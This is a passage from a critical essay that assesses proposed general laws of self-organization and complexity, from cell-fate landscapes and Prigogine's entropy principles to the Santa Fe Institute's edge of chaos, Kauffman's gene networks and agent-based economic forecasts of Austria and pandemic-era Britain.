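Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, extended these results to cells that change from one state to another. They listed every way two signals can control a choice among up to three cell states. Their maps cover all the valleys and the routes between them, whereas Thom's theorem describes only the neighbourhood of a jump. The maps also include a change missing from Thom's seven, in which the route out of one valley stops leading to a second valley and leads to a third instead. Rand and colleagues conclude that Waddington's metaphor is "literally true" of development. That goes too far, because their conditions exclude cycles, and the cells that form a mouse's backbone switch certain genes on and off about every two hours.

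Francis Corson and Eric Siggia used this approach to study the vulva of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Each cell in a row takes one of three fates, two that help to form the vulva and one that doesn't. The fate depends on two signals, one from a nearby anchor cell and one that passes between neighbouring cells. Corson and Siggia modelled this as a landscape with three valleys that the two signals tilt, without representing any individual genes.

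Corson and Siggia had to find out how the valleys were connected. According to *A geometrical perspective on development* (Raju and Siggia, 2023), the most useful evidence came from experiments that destroyed the worm's anchor cell at different times. If the anchor cell died early, every cell took the default fate, and if it died late, the vulva was normal. If it died at an intermediate time, the two vulval fates appeared in equal proportions. Those proportions should have depended on the timing if the three valleys lay in a row, so Corson and Siggia chose a landscape in which a cell can pass directly between any two valleys.

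They fitted the model to the final fates of cells in worms with altered signals, then used it to predict what would happen if the signals changed at particular times. In 2017 they reported that it also correctly predicted experiments in which small changes to the two signals had a large combined effect. This is encouraging, though Siggia is an author of both the model and the review that recommends it.

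Meritxell Sáez and colleagues ran a clearer test on mouse embryonic stem cells in a dish. They measured five molecular markers over five days while switching two signals on or off at different times, and sorted the cells into five types. The starting cells became either the forerunners of the front of the nervous system or an intermediate type. The intermediate cells then became either the forerunners of the spinal cord or mesoderm, the tissue that gives rise to muscle and bone. The team fitted a landscape to each of the two decisions and joined the landscapes at the intermediate type. They used the combined model to predict the results of new combinations and timings of the signals, ran those experiments, and found that the predictions were correct.

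Those predictions came before the data, unlike any from Zeeman's prison model. They support one fitted landscape for one kind of cell, so the verdict is that catastrophe theory held in a limited field. The landscape's shape and the effect of each signal came from the measurements and could not have come from Thom's theorem.

It is still difficult to tell which landscape is right. In the early mouse embryo, cells become either the embryo itself or a supporting tissue, and Raju and Siggia say that two landscapes remain possible for this decision. More precisely timed experiments could decide between them. Dechert, Gurevich and Heusler (2025), in *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points*, warn that the usual picture of a ball in a valley hides an important distinction. A cell may leave its valley because the valley has disappeared or because random fluctuations have carried it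 over the ridge. In the stem cells, the first decision looked like a disappearing valley, while the second was much more random.

Following individual cells would help settle such questions, but most methods that measure many molecules in a cell destroy it (Ham, Woodward and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping, modeling, and reprogramming cell-fate decision making systems*). Researchers therefore usually see different cells at different times and have to infer the route between them.

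## Is there a thermodynamic law of self-organization?

Outside physics, catastrophe theory usually lacked the potential function it needed. Thermodynamics supplies something similar for isolated systems, whose entropy increases until it reaches a maximum. From the 1940s on, physicists looked for a quantity that would play the same role for matter with energy flowing through it, which might have covered storms, cells and even cities. They found one that works close to equilibrium. Further from equilibrium, where convection and life occur, every candidate so far has met counterexamples, has turned out to cover only some systems, or has needed assumptions that its proponents did not supply.

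### Minimum entropy production

In 1945 the Brussels chemist Ilya Prigogine proved that certain systems near equilibrium settle into the state in which they produce entropy most slowly. He linked the theorem to living organisms from the start, according to the biographical entry *Prigogine, Ilya*.

Suppose that a metal block sits between a hot plate at temperature $T_h$ and a cold one at $T_c$, and that heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature. Heat that leaves a body at temperature *T* takes entropy with it equal to the heat divided by *T*, so the same heat adds more entropy to a cooler body than it removes from a warmer one. If the block is at $T_m$, the total entropy production is

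$$\sigma = c\left[(T_h - T_m)\left(\frac{1}{T_m}-\frac{1}{T_h}\right) + (T_m - T_c)\left(\frac{1}{T_c}-\frac{1}{T_m}\right)\right]$$

where *c* measures how easily heat flows. The block's temperature stops changing when it gains and loses heat at the same rate, which happens halfway between the plates. Entropy production is lowest at a slightly different temperature, $\sqrt{T_h T_c}$.

| Hot plate | Cold plate | Block in its steady state | Block at lowest entropy production |
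|---|---|---|---|
| 310 K | 290 K | 300 K | 299.8 K |
| 400 K | 200 K | 300 K | 282.8 K |

The two temperatures nearly coincide when the plates are similar, but not when the plates are very different. They coincide exactly under the assumptions of Prigogine's theorem, which are that each flow is strictly proportional to the thermodynamic force behind it (here the difference in 1/*T*), with constant coefficients, that the outside conditions stay fixed, and that the flows influence each other symmetrically. If a temperature difference drives some diffusion, for instance, a concentration difference must drive heat flow with the same coefficient.

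Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pointed out in 1975 that even simple linear circuits can break the rule. When a battery is connected to a resistor and a coil, the coil makes the current build up gradually from zero. The resistor gives off no heat at first and the most heat in the steady state, so entropy production is highest in the steady state.

The theorem therefore held only under limited conditions. Kay (2003), in *Some common slipups*, warned ecologists against applying it to living things, for which even the assumption that each small region is close to equilibrium is debatable. Prigogine's own textbook, *Modern Thermodynamics* (Kondepudi and Prigogine, 2015), states that far from equilibrium "there is no such general principle" for determining a system's state.

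### Patterns in heated fluids and chemical mixtures

Prigogine's dissipative structures are patterns that form in uniform matter far from equilibrium. The standard example is a thin layer of fluid with a warm plate below and a cool one above. For a small temperature difference, heat passes through the still fluid by conduction. Above a threshold, the fluid starts to turn over in regular rolls, with warm fluid rising on one side of each roll and cool fluid sinking on the other. The threshold depends on a single number:

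$$Ra = \frac{g\,\alpha\,\Delta T\,d^3}{\nu\chi}$$

Here *g* is gravity, *α* is how much the fluid expands per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature difference and *d* is the depth. Viscosity, *ν*, and the spread of heat by conduction, *χ*, both work against the motion. The rolls start when *Ra* reaches about 1,700. For water 5 mm deep at room temperature, that takes a difference of roughly 1 °C, and doubling the depth cuts the required difference to an eighth. Lord Rayleigh worked out the essentials from fluid mechanics in 1916, long before anyone spoke of dissipative structures. The hexagons Henri Bénard photographed in 1900 later turned out to come mainly from surface tension, so similar patterns can have different causes even in the same dish of fluid.

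Chemical mixtures can also form patterns in time. In the early 1950s the Soviet chemist Boris Belousov found a solution that kept changing colour back and forth, and Anatol Zhabotinsky later studied it in detail. The Brussels group's best-known model of such behaviour, the Brusselator, has two varying chemicals, *X* and *Y*, and two quantities that the experimenter keeps constant, *A* and *B*:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = A-(B+1)X+X^2Y, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = BX-X^2Y$$

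The concentrations can stay constant at *X* = *A* and *Y* = *B*/*A*, but this state is stable only while *B* is below 1 + *A*². If *A* is 1, the mixture settles when *B* is 1.5 and oscillates indefinitely when *B* is 3. The *X*²*Y* term makes the oscillation possible by letting *X* speed up its own production. Chemists objected that this reaction requires three molecules to meet at once, which rarely happens.

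Prigogine and Lefever (1968), in *Symmetry Breaking Instabilities in Dissipative Systems. II*, concluded that chemical dissipative structures, and order in open chemical systems, now had "a firm theoretical basis". This is fair for the Brusselator. But ordinary stability analysis of the rate equations gives the threshold 1 + *A*² without using entropy, so the result does not establish a thermodynamic law of self-organization.

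### The argument over stability

Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff thought they had a thermodynamic law of self-organization. When a small disturbance pushes a system away from its steady state, the system has an "excess entropy", a negative quantity that grows in size with the disturbance. If it always rises back towards zero, the disturbance dies away and the steady state is stable. The size of the excess entropy then falls like the height of a marble settling in a bowl, and mathematicians call a quantity with this property a Liapunov function.

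Keizer and Fox (1974), in *Qualms Regarding the Range of Validity of the Glansdorff-Prigogine Criterion for Stability*, analysed a reaction that speeds itself up and reached a different conclusion about its stability than the criterion gives. Glansdorff, Nicolis and Prigogine (1974), in *The Thermodynamic Stability Theory of Non-Equilibrium States*, replied in the same issue that the critics had misunderstood them. The two sides argued again in 1979, when Grégoire Nicolis and Prigogine reasserted that the excess entropy is a Liapunov function. Ronald Fox answered with a simple counterexample in *The "Excess Entropy" around Nonequilibrium Steady States* (1980).

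Part of the dispute was whether the criterion is sufficient or necessary for stability. *The Coordinate Reaction Model* (2021) points out that a steady state that fails the test may still be stable, although any state that passes is, so a failure has to be resolved by going back to the rate equations. This is a serious limitation, because a theory of dissipative structures needs to predict when the uniform state becomes unstable.

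Wilhelm and Hänggi (1999), in *What can be stated by the Glansdorff–Prigogine criterion*, examined how much the criterion can establish about chemical networks in general. When the concentrations are unknown, it guarantees stability only if every reaction has chemicals with varying concentrations on just one side. Even the simplest reaction outside that class, in which *X* turns into *Y* and back, can contribute a destabilizing term away from equilibrium. Wilhelm and Hänggi also discussed a network that oscillates although none of its reactions speeds up its own product, which contradicts a common claim that unstable chemical systems need such a reaction. The network as a whole still has that kind of feedback, because one chemical turns into a catalyst for making more of itself, so a looser form of the claim still holds.

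The Brussels group had another candidate, the "universal evolution criterion". Entropy production is a sum of forces, each multiplied by its corresponding flow. Under this criterion, the part of its change due to changes in the forces can't be positive while outside conditions stay fixed. As *Extended Local-Equilibrium Thermodynamics from Chemical Jump Processes* explains, total entropy production can still rise, because the part due to changes in the flows can have either sign. So the criterion restricts how a system changes but doesn't provide a quantity that always decreases as it does. Glansdorff (1987) nevertheless presented it as implying the creation of order and applying to living systems.

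Landauer's other objection would apply to any rule based on conditions close to a steady state. If particles jostle between two valleys and only the slope on the left side of the ridge is heated, particles from the left valley cross more easily and more of them end up on the right, although nothing at the bottom of either valley has changed. Measurements taken only at the bottoms therefore can't show which valley will hold more particles. In his 1978 Physics Today article, *Stability in the Dissipative Steady State*, Landauer stressed that noise has a stronger influence on driven steady states than on equilibrium.

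### From crystals to cities

The broadest criticism came from the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, whose *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life* (1981) compared convection rolls with crystals and magnets. A liquid looks the same in every direction until it freezes into a crystal, whose atoms line up along particular directions. They line up this way because it lowers their free energy (here the thermodynamic quantity, not Friston's, which is related to a model's surprise). The crystal is then rigid, so pushing one end moves the other.

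Anderson and Stein found no comparable rigidity in driven systems, and no mathematical reason to expect it. When a fluid is heated harder, its steady rolls start to waver, then become chaotic. A laser produces one clean wave only because engineers place its mirrors carefully, whereas natural lasers in space don't select a single wave. Anderson and Stein called the Brussels attempts to find a quantity whose extreme value determines the state "simply incorrect" in the few cases where they had a definite meaning.

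They went too far in doubting that stable dissipative structures exist in any inanimate system, since convection rolls can stay steady for as long as an experimenter maintains the conditions. A pattern that depends on the walls of its container is still real. But they were fair to complain that there was no general theory. Physicists have since explained many patterns near the thresholds where they form, by working from the equations of each fluid or reaction. Pierre Hohenberg, who co-wrote a standard review of that research, told *Scientific American* that he didn't know of one phenomenon that Prigogine's theory had explained. The physicist Cosma Shalizi quotes him in the Notebooks page *Dissipative structures* (1997).

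Shalizi also cites the biologist Arthur Winfree's objection to the Brussels group's favourite chemical example, the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction. Winfree wrote that the mixture is "perfectly stable in its uniform quiescence" and needs a disturbance to start its waves, whereas in the theory, patterns form when the uniform state becomes unstable. Some recipes oscillate without a disturbance, so the objection applies only to those that need one.

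Anderson and Stein accepted that life keeps its structure by producing entropy in its surroundings, but did not think this explained life's origin. Others extended the idea to societies. Judge (1983), in *Development through Alternation*, applied Prigogine's "order through fluctuation" to human development, observing that the world system is nowhere near equilibrium. Any town fits that description, since it would soon fail without food and fuel, but so does a candle flame, which means that distance from equilibrium does not distinguish societies from much simpler systems.

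Prigogine's colleagues Peter Allen and Michèle Sanglier built a model of towns around 1980. In it, people moved towards jobs, the population at each place grew by a version of the logistic equation, and new industries appeared at random places. Clusters of large and small towns formed, and their positions depended on early chance events. The model is useful to planners, but it took its content from economics and geography and its style from chemistry, and it did not draw on any thermodynamic law.

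### Maximum entropy production and the climate

In 1975 the Australian climate scientist Garth Paltridge divided the Earth into ten bands of latitude and chose the flow of heat between them that made entropy production as large as possible. The resulting temperatures and cloud cover were close to the real ones, although he had no derivation for the rule. It doesn't contradict Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production, which applies when a known law fixes each flow. Paltridge's rule is a way to guess the flow in a turbulent atmosphere that could carry more heat or less.

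Two boxes are enough to show how it works. With no heat flow between them, let the tropics be $D_0$ degrees warmer than the high latitudes. A flow *F* cools the tropics and warms the high latitudes, so the difference *D* falls:

$$D = D_0 - cF$$

Entropy production is nearly proportional to *F* × *D*, because the average temperature changes little. Substituting for *F* gives $D(D_0-D)/c$, which peaks at $D = D_0/2$. The table uses $D_0 = 80$ degrees and $c = 1$.

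| Heat flow *F* | Difference *D* | *F* × *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Moving heat between the boxes produces no entropy when the flow is zero, or when the flow is so large that the boxes have the same temperature.

In 2001, Ralph Lorenz and colleagues applied a two-box model to Earth, Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. A common way to estimate heat transport on another world is to multiply Earth's value by the relative air pressure and divide it by the square of the relative rotation rate. Titan has about 1.5 times Earth's surface pressure and turns once in 16 days, so by this scaling its air should carry heat nearly 400 times as readily as Earth's, and its poles should be almost exactly as warm as its equator. Spacecraft data instead suggested a difference of a few degrees, at a surface temperature of around 94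 K, and the model gave a difference of that size when entropy production was at its maximum. Mars has less than 1% of Earth's air pressure, and Lorenz and colleagues thought maximum entropy production matched its observed temperatures better than scaling from Earth did.

This was a good kind of test because Paltridge had developed the rule for Earth, but the model has few boxes and the measurements were rough. In 2007 the atmospheric physicist Richard Goody re-examined the test and added Venus, whose dense atmosphere keeps its surface at nearly the same temperature everywhere. He concluded that the data did not justify the claim, but allowed that the principle might still hold under the right constraints. For instance, a planet's rotation affects how its winds carry heat, and the two-box rule does not account for it. However, a supporter can rescue almost any failed prediction by adding a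 constraint afterwards.

Roderick Dewar tried to supply the missing derivation of maximum entropy production in 2003 and 2005. He applied the physicist Edwin Jaynes's advice, to choose the most uncertain probabilities that fit what one knows, to whole histories of a system's particles. In 2007 Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker found an error that invalidated the derivation in the most important case, far from equilibrium, where flows are no longer proportional to forces. In 2009 Dewar recast the principle as a method of inference, in which a wrong prediction means that the modeller has left out a relevant constraint. On that reading, the principle is not testable as stated, though a climate model built with it is.

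### England's driven matter

The physicist Jeremy England started from firmer mathematics. For a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, the probability of a microscopic path and the probability of its exact reverse are related by

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

where Δ*S* is the entropy the path produces and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A change that produces 10*k* of entropy is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

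In 2013 England used this relation to set a lower limit on the heat that anything gives off when it copies itself. The limit rises with the logarithm of the ratio between the rate at which it multiplies and the rate at which it falls apart. For an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years, that ratio is about 35,000. The limit is then 6 or 7 kilocalories per mole, and the real reaction gives off roughly 10. The result is informative, but a lower limit on the heat given off by copying gives no reason to expect things that copy themselves to appear.

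England also suggested, more boldly, that matter under a steady drive tends to find arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating energy, an idea that some advocates of faster AI development later adopted. The equation doesn't imply this, because it compares a path with its own reverse, and predicting what a system becomes requires comparing different destinations. A change that produces 10*k* of entropy may require crossing a high barrier, so the system nearly always makes another change that produces 5*k*. Landauer's two valleys illustrate much the same problem. In 2018 Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes used simple models to argue that more dissipation doesn't always make lifelike processes more efficient.

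Some simulations gave partial support. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England found that random chemical networks sometimes settled into states that drew unusually strongly on their energy supply. In 2021 England and others studied a different quantity, which they called "rattling", that measures how strongly a system is randomly jostled in each arrangement. Small robots flapping their arms inside a ring spent most of their time in arrangements with little rattling, and measurements of rattling predicted which ones. This makes sense because a system quickly leaves states where it is strongly jostled and stays longer in calm ones. The result held for systems whose motion is messy enough to count as random. A calm state can still dissipate plenty of energy.

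### A law of increasing functional information

In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and seven colleagues proposed a "missing law" of nature in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It concerns functional information, which measures how rare a useful arrangement is:

$$I = -\log_2 f$$

Here *f* is the fraction of possible arrangements that perform a function at or above a given level. If one RNA sequence in a million binds a target at least that well, its functional information is about 20 bits. The proposed law is that functional information increases when many arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. Wong and colleagues meant it to cover minerals and stars as well as organisms, and they counted simple persistence as a function. They noted that the number of Earth's minerals had grown from about 20 at the birth of the solar system to nearly 6,000.

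Put that way, the law nearly restates the definition of selection. Yet it isn't always true. Manfred Eigen showed in the 1970s that copying errors can overwhelm selection. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 units copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals, with a 1% chance of error at each unit. Only about one copy in 23,000 is perfect, so the faster sequence disappears from the population. With 100 units, more than a third of the copies are perfect, and the sequence survives. The law therefore needs a condition on copying accuracy, at least for things that copy themselves.

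Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in a 2024 letter to the journal that evolution isn't driven by, or towards, increasing information and complexity. Some cave fish, for example, have lost their eyes. A defender of the law could reply that the fish gained functional information about saving energy, but choosing the function to fit the case can protect the law from counterexamples, just as adding constraints can protect maximum entropy production. To test the law, researchers would have to name the function first and then estimate what fraction of all possible arrangements perform it. They can do that for short strands of RNA in a laboratory, but nobody knows how to list the possible arrangements of a star.

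## Did the Santa Fe Institute find general principles of complex adaptive systems?

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico have not found a principle that holds for all complex adaptive systems. They hoped to find general laws by studying adaptation, mostly through simulations, whereas Prigogine and his successors had looked for them in thermodynamics. Other researchers checked the simulations behind two well-known candidates, the edge of chaos and Stuart Kauffman's rule for the number of cell types, and cast doubt on both. Genetic algorithms and agent-based models have done better as tools, though the most thoroughly tested agent-based model of an economy forecasts growth only as well as simple statistical methods.

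In a 1993 lecture that Horgan quotes, John Holland said that general principles of complex adaptive systems could help solve problems such as trade balances, AIDS, mental health and computer viruses. He thought economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks were alike enough to share these principles. A principle would count as a discovery only if immunologists and economists could each learn something measurable from it that they didn't already know. Observing that immune systems and economies both have many parts that adapt doesn't qualify, because it only repeats the definition of a complex adaptive system.

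"Complex" also had no agreed definition. Horgan reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd had collected at least 31 definitions of complexity. One of them measures a text's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Like Shannon's measure, it therefore scores random typing higher than *Finnegans Wake*.

### The edge of chaos

According to the most popular definition, complex systems lie at the border between rigid order and chaos. The evidence came from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all follow one rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has to cover eight patterns, from 000 to 111. If each cell adopts the majority value of the three, four of the patterns produce a 1.

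Christopher Langton described each rule by a number, *λ*, which for these cells is the share of patterns that produce a 1. The majority rule has a *λ* of 0.5. Langton sampled many rules and found that as *λ* rises from zero, the typical rule first produces frozen patterns, then repeating ones, then long-lived irregular ones, and finally ones that look random. He suggested that automata capable of serious computation are most likely to occur just before the random stage.

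Norman Packard tested this by evolving rules for a task. A row of cells had to turn entirely to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and entirely to 0s otherwise. This is hard because each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. Having each cell adopt the majority state in its neighbourhood fails, because any block of four or more equal cells stays as it is. Packard started with random rules, kept those that scored best, and recombined and mutated them for 100 generations. The surviving rules clustered around *λ* values of 0.24 and 0.83, close to where he had located the transitions to chaos. He concluded that evolution favours the edge of chaos when a task demands complex computation.

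In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment 30 times with 100 rules in each run. Their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near Packard's values.

They also explained why a good rule for this task should have a *λ* close to 0.5. The task treats 0s and 1s alike. If most patterns produce a 0, the rule will remove 1s from some rows that start with a small majority of 1s. Once the 1s are in the minority, a rule that otherwise works will turn the whole row to 0s, which is the wrong answer. The best rule they knew of, which three other researchers had designed by hand, has a *λ* of exactly 0.5. That is the middle of the supposedly chaotic range, but the rule doesn't behave chaotically.

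When Mitchell and colleagues chose the survivors at random, the share of 1s in the rules drifted towards 0.5, because most random strings of 0s and 1s contain about half of each. When they selected the successful rules instead, the share ended slightly to one side of 0.5, because those rules specialised. One type filled the row with 0s unless the row contained a large block of 1s, which it enlarged.

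This removes Packard's evidence, but it doesn't refute every version of the idea. Mitchell and colleagues couldn't obtain all of Packard's settings, and acknowledged that a task with this symmetry is a poor test of a general link between *λ* and computation. Langton had also claimed that *λ* predicts behaviour well only when there are enough possible rules. But Mitchell told Horgan that the idea's supporters kept changing their definition in response to criticism, and called it "a moving target".

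A narrower claim has held up in artificial neural networks, where the edge of chaos is the point at which small differences between inputs neither fade nor grow from layer to layer. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues found that engineers can train very deep networks of a basic kind only if their random starting weights put them near this point. The result gives no reason to think that immune systems or economies evolve towards the edge of chaos.

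### Kauffman's gene networks

Kauffman made a more precise prediction. In 1969 he modelled genes as on-off switches. Each gene takes signals from two others, chosen at random, and a random rule determines whether it is on or off next for each combination of those signals. All the genes update together.

For example, suppose a network has three genes. At each step, gene A takes the state B had in the previous step, B takes the state A had, and C turns on only if A and B were both on. If every gene is off, they all stay off, and if every gene is on, they all stay on. If only A is on, then only B is on in the next step, then only A again, and so on. The five other starting states all lead to one of these three patterns, so the network has three attractors.

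Liver cells and nerve cells have the same genes, but different genes are active in each. Kauffman proposed that each cell type is an attractor of the same gene network. In his simulations, which included almost no biological detail, the number of attractors appeared to grow as the square root of the number of genes. The biological data of the time seemed to show the same relation across species. For humans, then thought to have about 100,000 genes, the rule gives 316 cell types, close to the roughly 250 that biologists had counted.

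Later evidence undermined both halves of the match. Humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, for which the rule gives about 141 cell types. That alone does not refute the rule, because the number of human cell types depends on how finely biologists divide them. The comparison between species is a bigger problem, because the original data used the amount of DNA in a cell to estimate its number of genes, which is unreliable. The worm *C. elegans* has about as many genes as a human, so the rule gives it about the same number of cell types, although the adult worm has fewer than a thousand body cells.

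The square-root scaling was also wrong for the model itself. *Random Boolean Networks* (Drossel, 2007) recounts that it was accepted until researchers had much more powerful computers and found faster growth in larger networks. *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks* (Samuelsson and Troein, 2003) proved that the average number of attractors eventually grows faster than any power of the number of genes, *N*.

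Their proof counts attractors by the number of steps they take to repeat. A network of *N* genes has 2ᴺ states. With random rules, the average chance that a state leads straight back to itself is 1 in 2ᴺ, so a network of any size has one unchanging state on average. Longer cycles become more common as networks grow:

| Steps before the pattern repeats | Average number, in large networks, grows as |
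|---|---|
| 1 | constant |
| 2 or 3 | *N*^(1/3) |
| 4 or 5 | *N* |
| 6 | *N*^(7/3) |
| 7 | *N*³ |

For any power of *N* that someone might propose, some longer cycle grows faster.

Kauffman missed most of the attractors because he started each network from at most 200 states, and a search that small seldom finds the many attractors that are hard to reach. Samuelsson and Troein also got a square root when they used 100 starting states per network, but the number of attractors grew faster with network size when they used more. Kauffman's square-root relation therefore depended on how many starting states he used. A rough curve fitted to Samuelsson and Troein's results gives a network of 10,000 genes about ten trillion attractors instead of 100, though they called this a wild extrapolation. For networks in which each gene has a single input, *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model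 is exponential* (2023) proves that the growth is exponential.

Kauffman returned to the subject as a co-author of *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019), which quotes Drossel's verdict that the biological data and the simulation data were "both incorrect". It also describes a possible repair, which is to let the simulated genes update at different times, as real genes do, or with some noise. Many of the attractors then disappear, and the number that remain again grows roughly as the square root of *N*. This makes the model more realistic, but the square-root law for cell types that it was supposed to explain has not held up.

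The idea that cell types are attractors has lasted much better. Biologists who fit landscapes to developing cells rely on it, although they infer the attractors from measurements of particular cells instead of deriving them from random networks.

### Doubts inside the institute

By 1995 some of the institute's own scientists were telling Horgan they had doubts. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found it, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers notice that a simulation looks like something in nature and immediately treat it as a decent model of that thing. The square-root rule is a good example of this. Mitchell said she didn't know what a unified theory of complex systems would mean. She thought one could say that all such systems follow the same principles, but that it wouldn't be very useful. James Crutchfield, her co-author on the automata work,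 said that a theory that applies to everything "may really apply to nothing", and he wanted mechanisms as well as statistics.

The defenders gave different answers. The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration, which is hard to accept because the boldest claim came from Holland's own lecture. Langton suggested that science might become more like poetry, but that would mean giving up on testing. Kauffman shared some of the critics' worries about simulations that lose their connection to the real world, but said that in his own he was "almost always" trying to work out how something real works. Per Bak, whose sandpile model some considered the leading candidate for a unified theory, said the aim was to explain "something about everything". That aim is reasonable if the "something" is specific enough to check in each case.

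Computer models of complex systems can be tested even if nobody can prove them true. Horgan thought a 1994 paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had refuted the whole approach. They argued that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system, because our knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. The same is true of weather models, but meteorologists can still count how often a model's forecasts are right and compare them with a rival's. Economists have now done this with agent-based models.

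### Genetic algorithms

Holland developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and 1970s, before the institute existed. Packard and Mitchell used it to evolve their automata. Each candidate solution is a string of symbols. The algorithm scores the candidates, keeps the best, and makes new ones by joining part of one string to part of another and changing a few symbols at random.

Mitchell and colleagues studied cellular automata with 2¹²⁸ possible rules, more than 10³⁸. The genetic algorithm tried only a few thousand in each run, yet it found rules that got up to 95% of cells right. It never matched the hand-designed rule, which got about 98%, and running it for three times as long didn't help. The specialised rules that did well early on left the population far from better, more balanced ones.

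Engineers have used methods related to the genetic algorithm for problems that are hard to solve by calculation. In 2006, for example, NASA launched small satellites with an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Yet David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method beats any other when the results are averaged over all possible problems. A genetic algorithm does well only when the problem suits it, for instance when parts of two good solutions often combine into a better one. Its successes therefore don't establish a general law of adaptation.

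### Forecasting an economy with agents

An agent-based model simulates individual people and firms that follow simple rules, then adds up what they do. Economists had the idea before the institute existed. Barbara Bergmann built a data-based model of the American economy in 1974, according to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024). According to the same review, a model of Austria has had the most impact so far of any agent-based model of a whole economy.

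In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues modeled each of Austria's about 8.8 million people and more than half a million firms, in 62 industries. They took most of the numbers, such as tax rates and how much each industry buys from the others, from official statistics. In each simulated quarter, firms forecast growth and inflation, decide how much to produce, borrow and hire, and then sell to customers who find them partly by chance. The researchers started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the results.

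They compared these forecasts with forecasts from four standard methods. An autoregression (AR) predicts GDP growth from the previous quarter's growth. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the previous values of several quantities, and a vector error-correction model (VECM) adds long-run relations between them. In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type that central banks commonly use, households and firms plan ahead optimally. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in forecasts of the level of GDP, roughly in percent, calculated from the published comparisons.

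| Quarters ahead | Agent-based | AR | VAR | VECM | DSGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

The agent-based model's GDP forecast errors did not differ significantly from those of the AR or the VAR at any horizon. With only 39 overlapping forecasts, even the large difference from the VAR at three years could be due to chance. The VECM had the lowest error at every horizon. An earlier version, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), claimed that the model could "significantly outperform" VAR and DSGE models in the long run. The published version claims only that it can compete with them.

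This is still an achievement, because critics had long said that agent-based models could be made to fit any data but couldn't forecast. But the model may tie with the AR partly because its simulated firms predict GDP with the same kind of one-variable rule, and their expectations largely drive GDP growth in the model over two or three years. The forecasts also used revised data and input–output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. Austria publishes these tables four to five years late, so nobody could have made the same forecasts at the time.

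The detail is useful because a government can't use a one-variable equation to work out which industries a policy will hurt. But the model's accuracy varies by industry. It forecast construction better than a VAR of the industries did at every horizon, but its three-year error for real estate was almost four times the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real estate error to the way national accounts estimate rents.

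### The pandemic forecast

On 21 May 2020, a group at Oxford publicly predicted that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

Their model followed 55 industries day by day, as each used up its stocks, ordered more supplies and hired or fired workers. The usual assumption that production needs every input in fixed proportions gives absurd results in a lockdown. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals for staff and clients, so under that assumption closing restaurants would stop steel production. The group therefore had industry analysts judge which inputs each industry could not do without for two months. For steelmakers, these included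 iron and energy but not restaurant meals.

The forecast meets the timing requirement fairly well, though when it was made the lockdown had been in force for two months and half the quarter was over. Pichler and colleagues also examined how much of their success was luck. In their simulations, severe shocks with rigid production make the economy collapse almost completely, while mild shocks with flexible production cause too small a recession. Several combinations in between fit the national total about equally well, so matching it is weak evidence for any one of them. For individual industries, the original forecast was wrong by 14 percentage points on average, and even the revised model did badly on air transport and car manufacturing.

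It is also debatable how much this success owes to complexity science. One of the group, Doyne Farmer, has a post at the Santa Fe Institute, but the model has only one firm for each industry and one household, so it does not simulate many agents adapting to each other. Its main advantage came from asking people who knew the industries.

### Evaluations from 2024 to 2026

Agent-based forecasting has since spread. The Bank of Canada has a model in the same tradition, and *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) presents fast software that researchers at the Bank of Italy helped develop for running the Austrian model. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tests a new model on 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the Austrian model's, but none of the models predicted investment well in its Austrian example.

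Hommes and Poledna make the boldest recent claim in *Forecasting economic crises* (2026). They report that their model of the euro area outperforms standard benchmarks and predicts the start of the 2008 recession without any outside shock. If that holds up, the model has a clear advantage over the standard ones, which missed the crisis. But Hommes and Poledna built it years after 2008, knowing what had happened, so correctly forecasting the next recession would be much stronger evidence.

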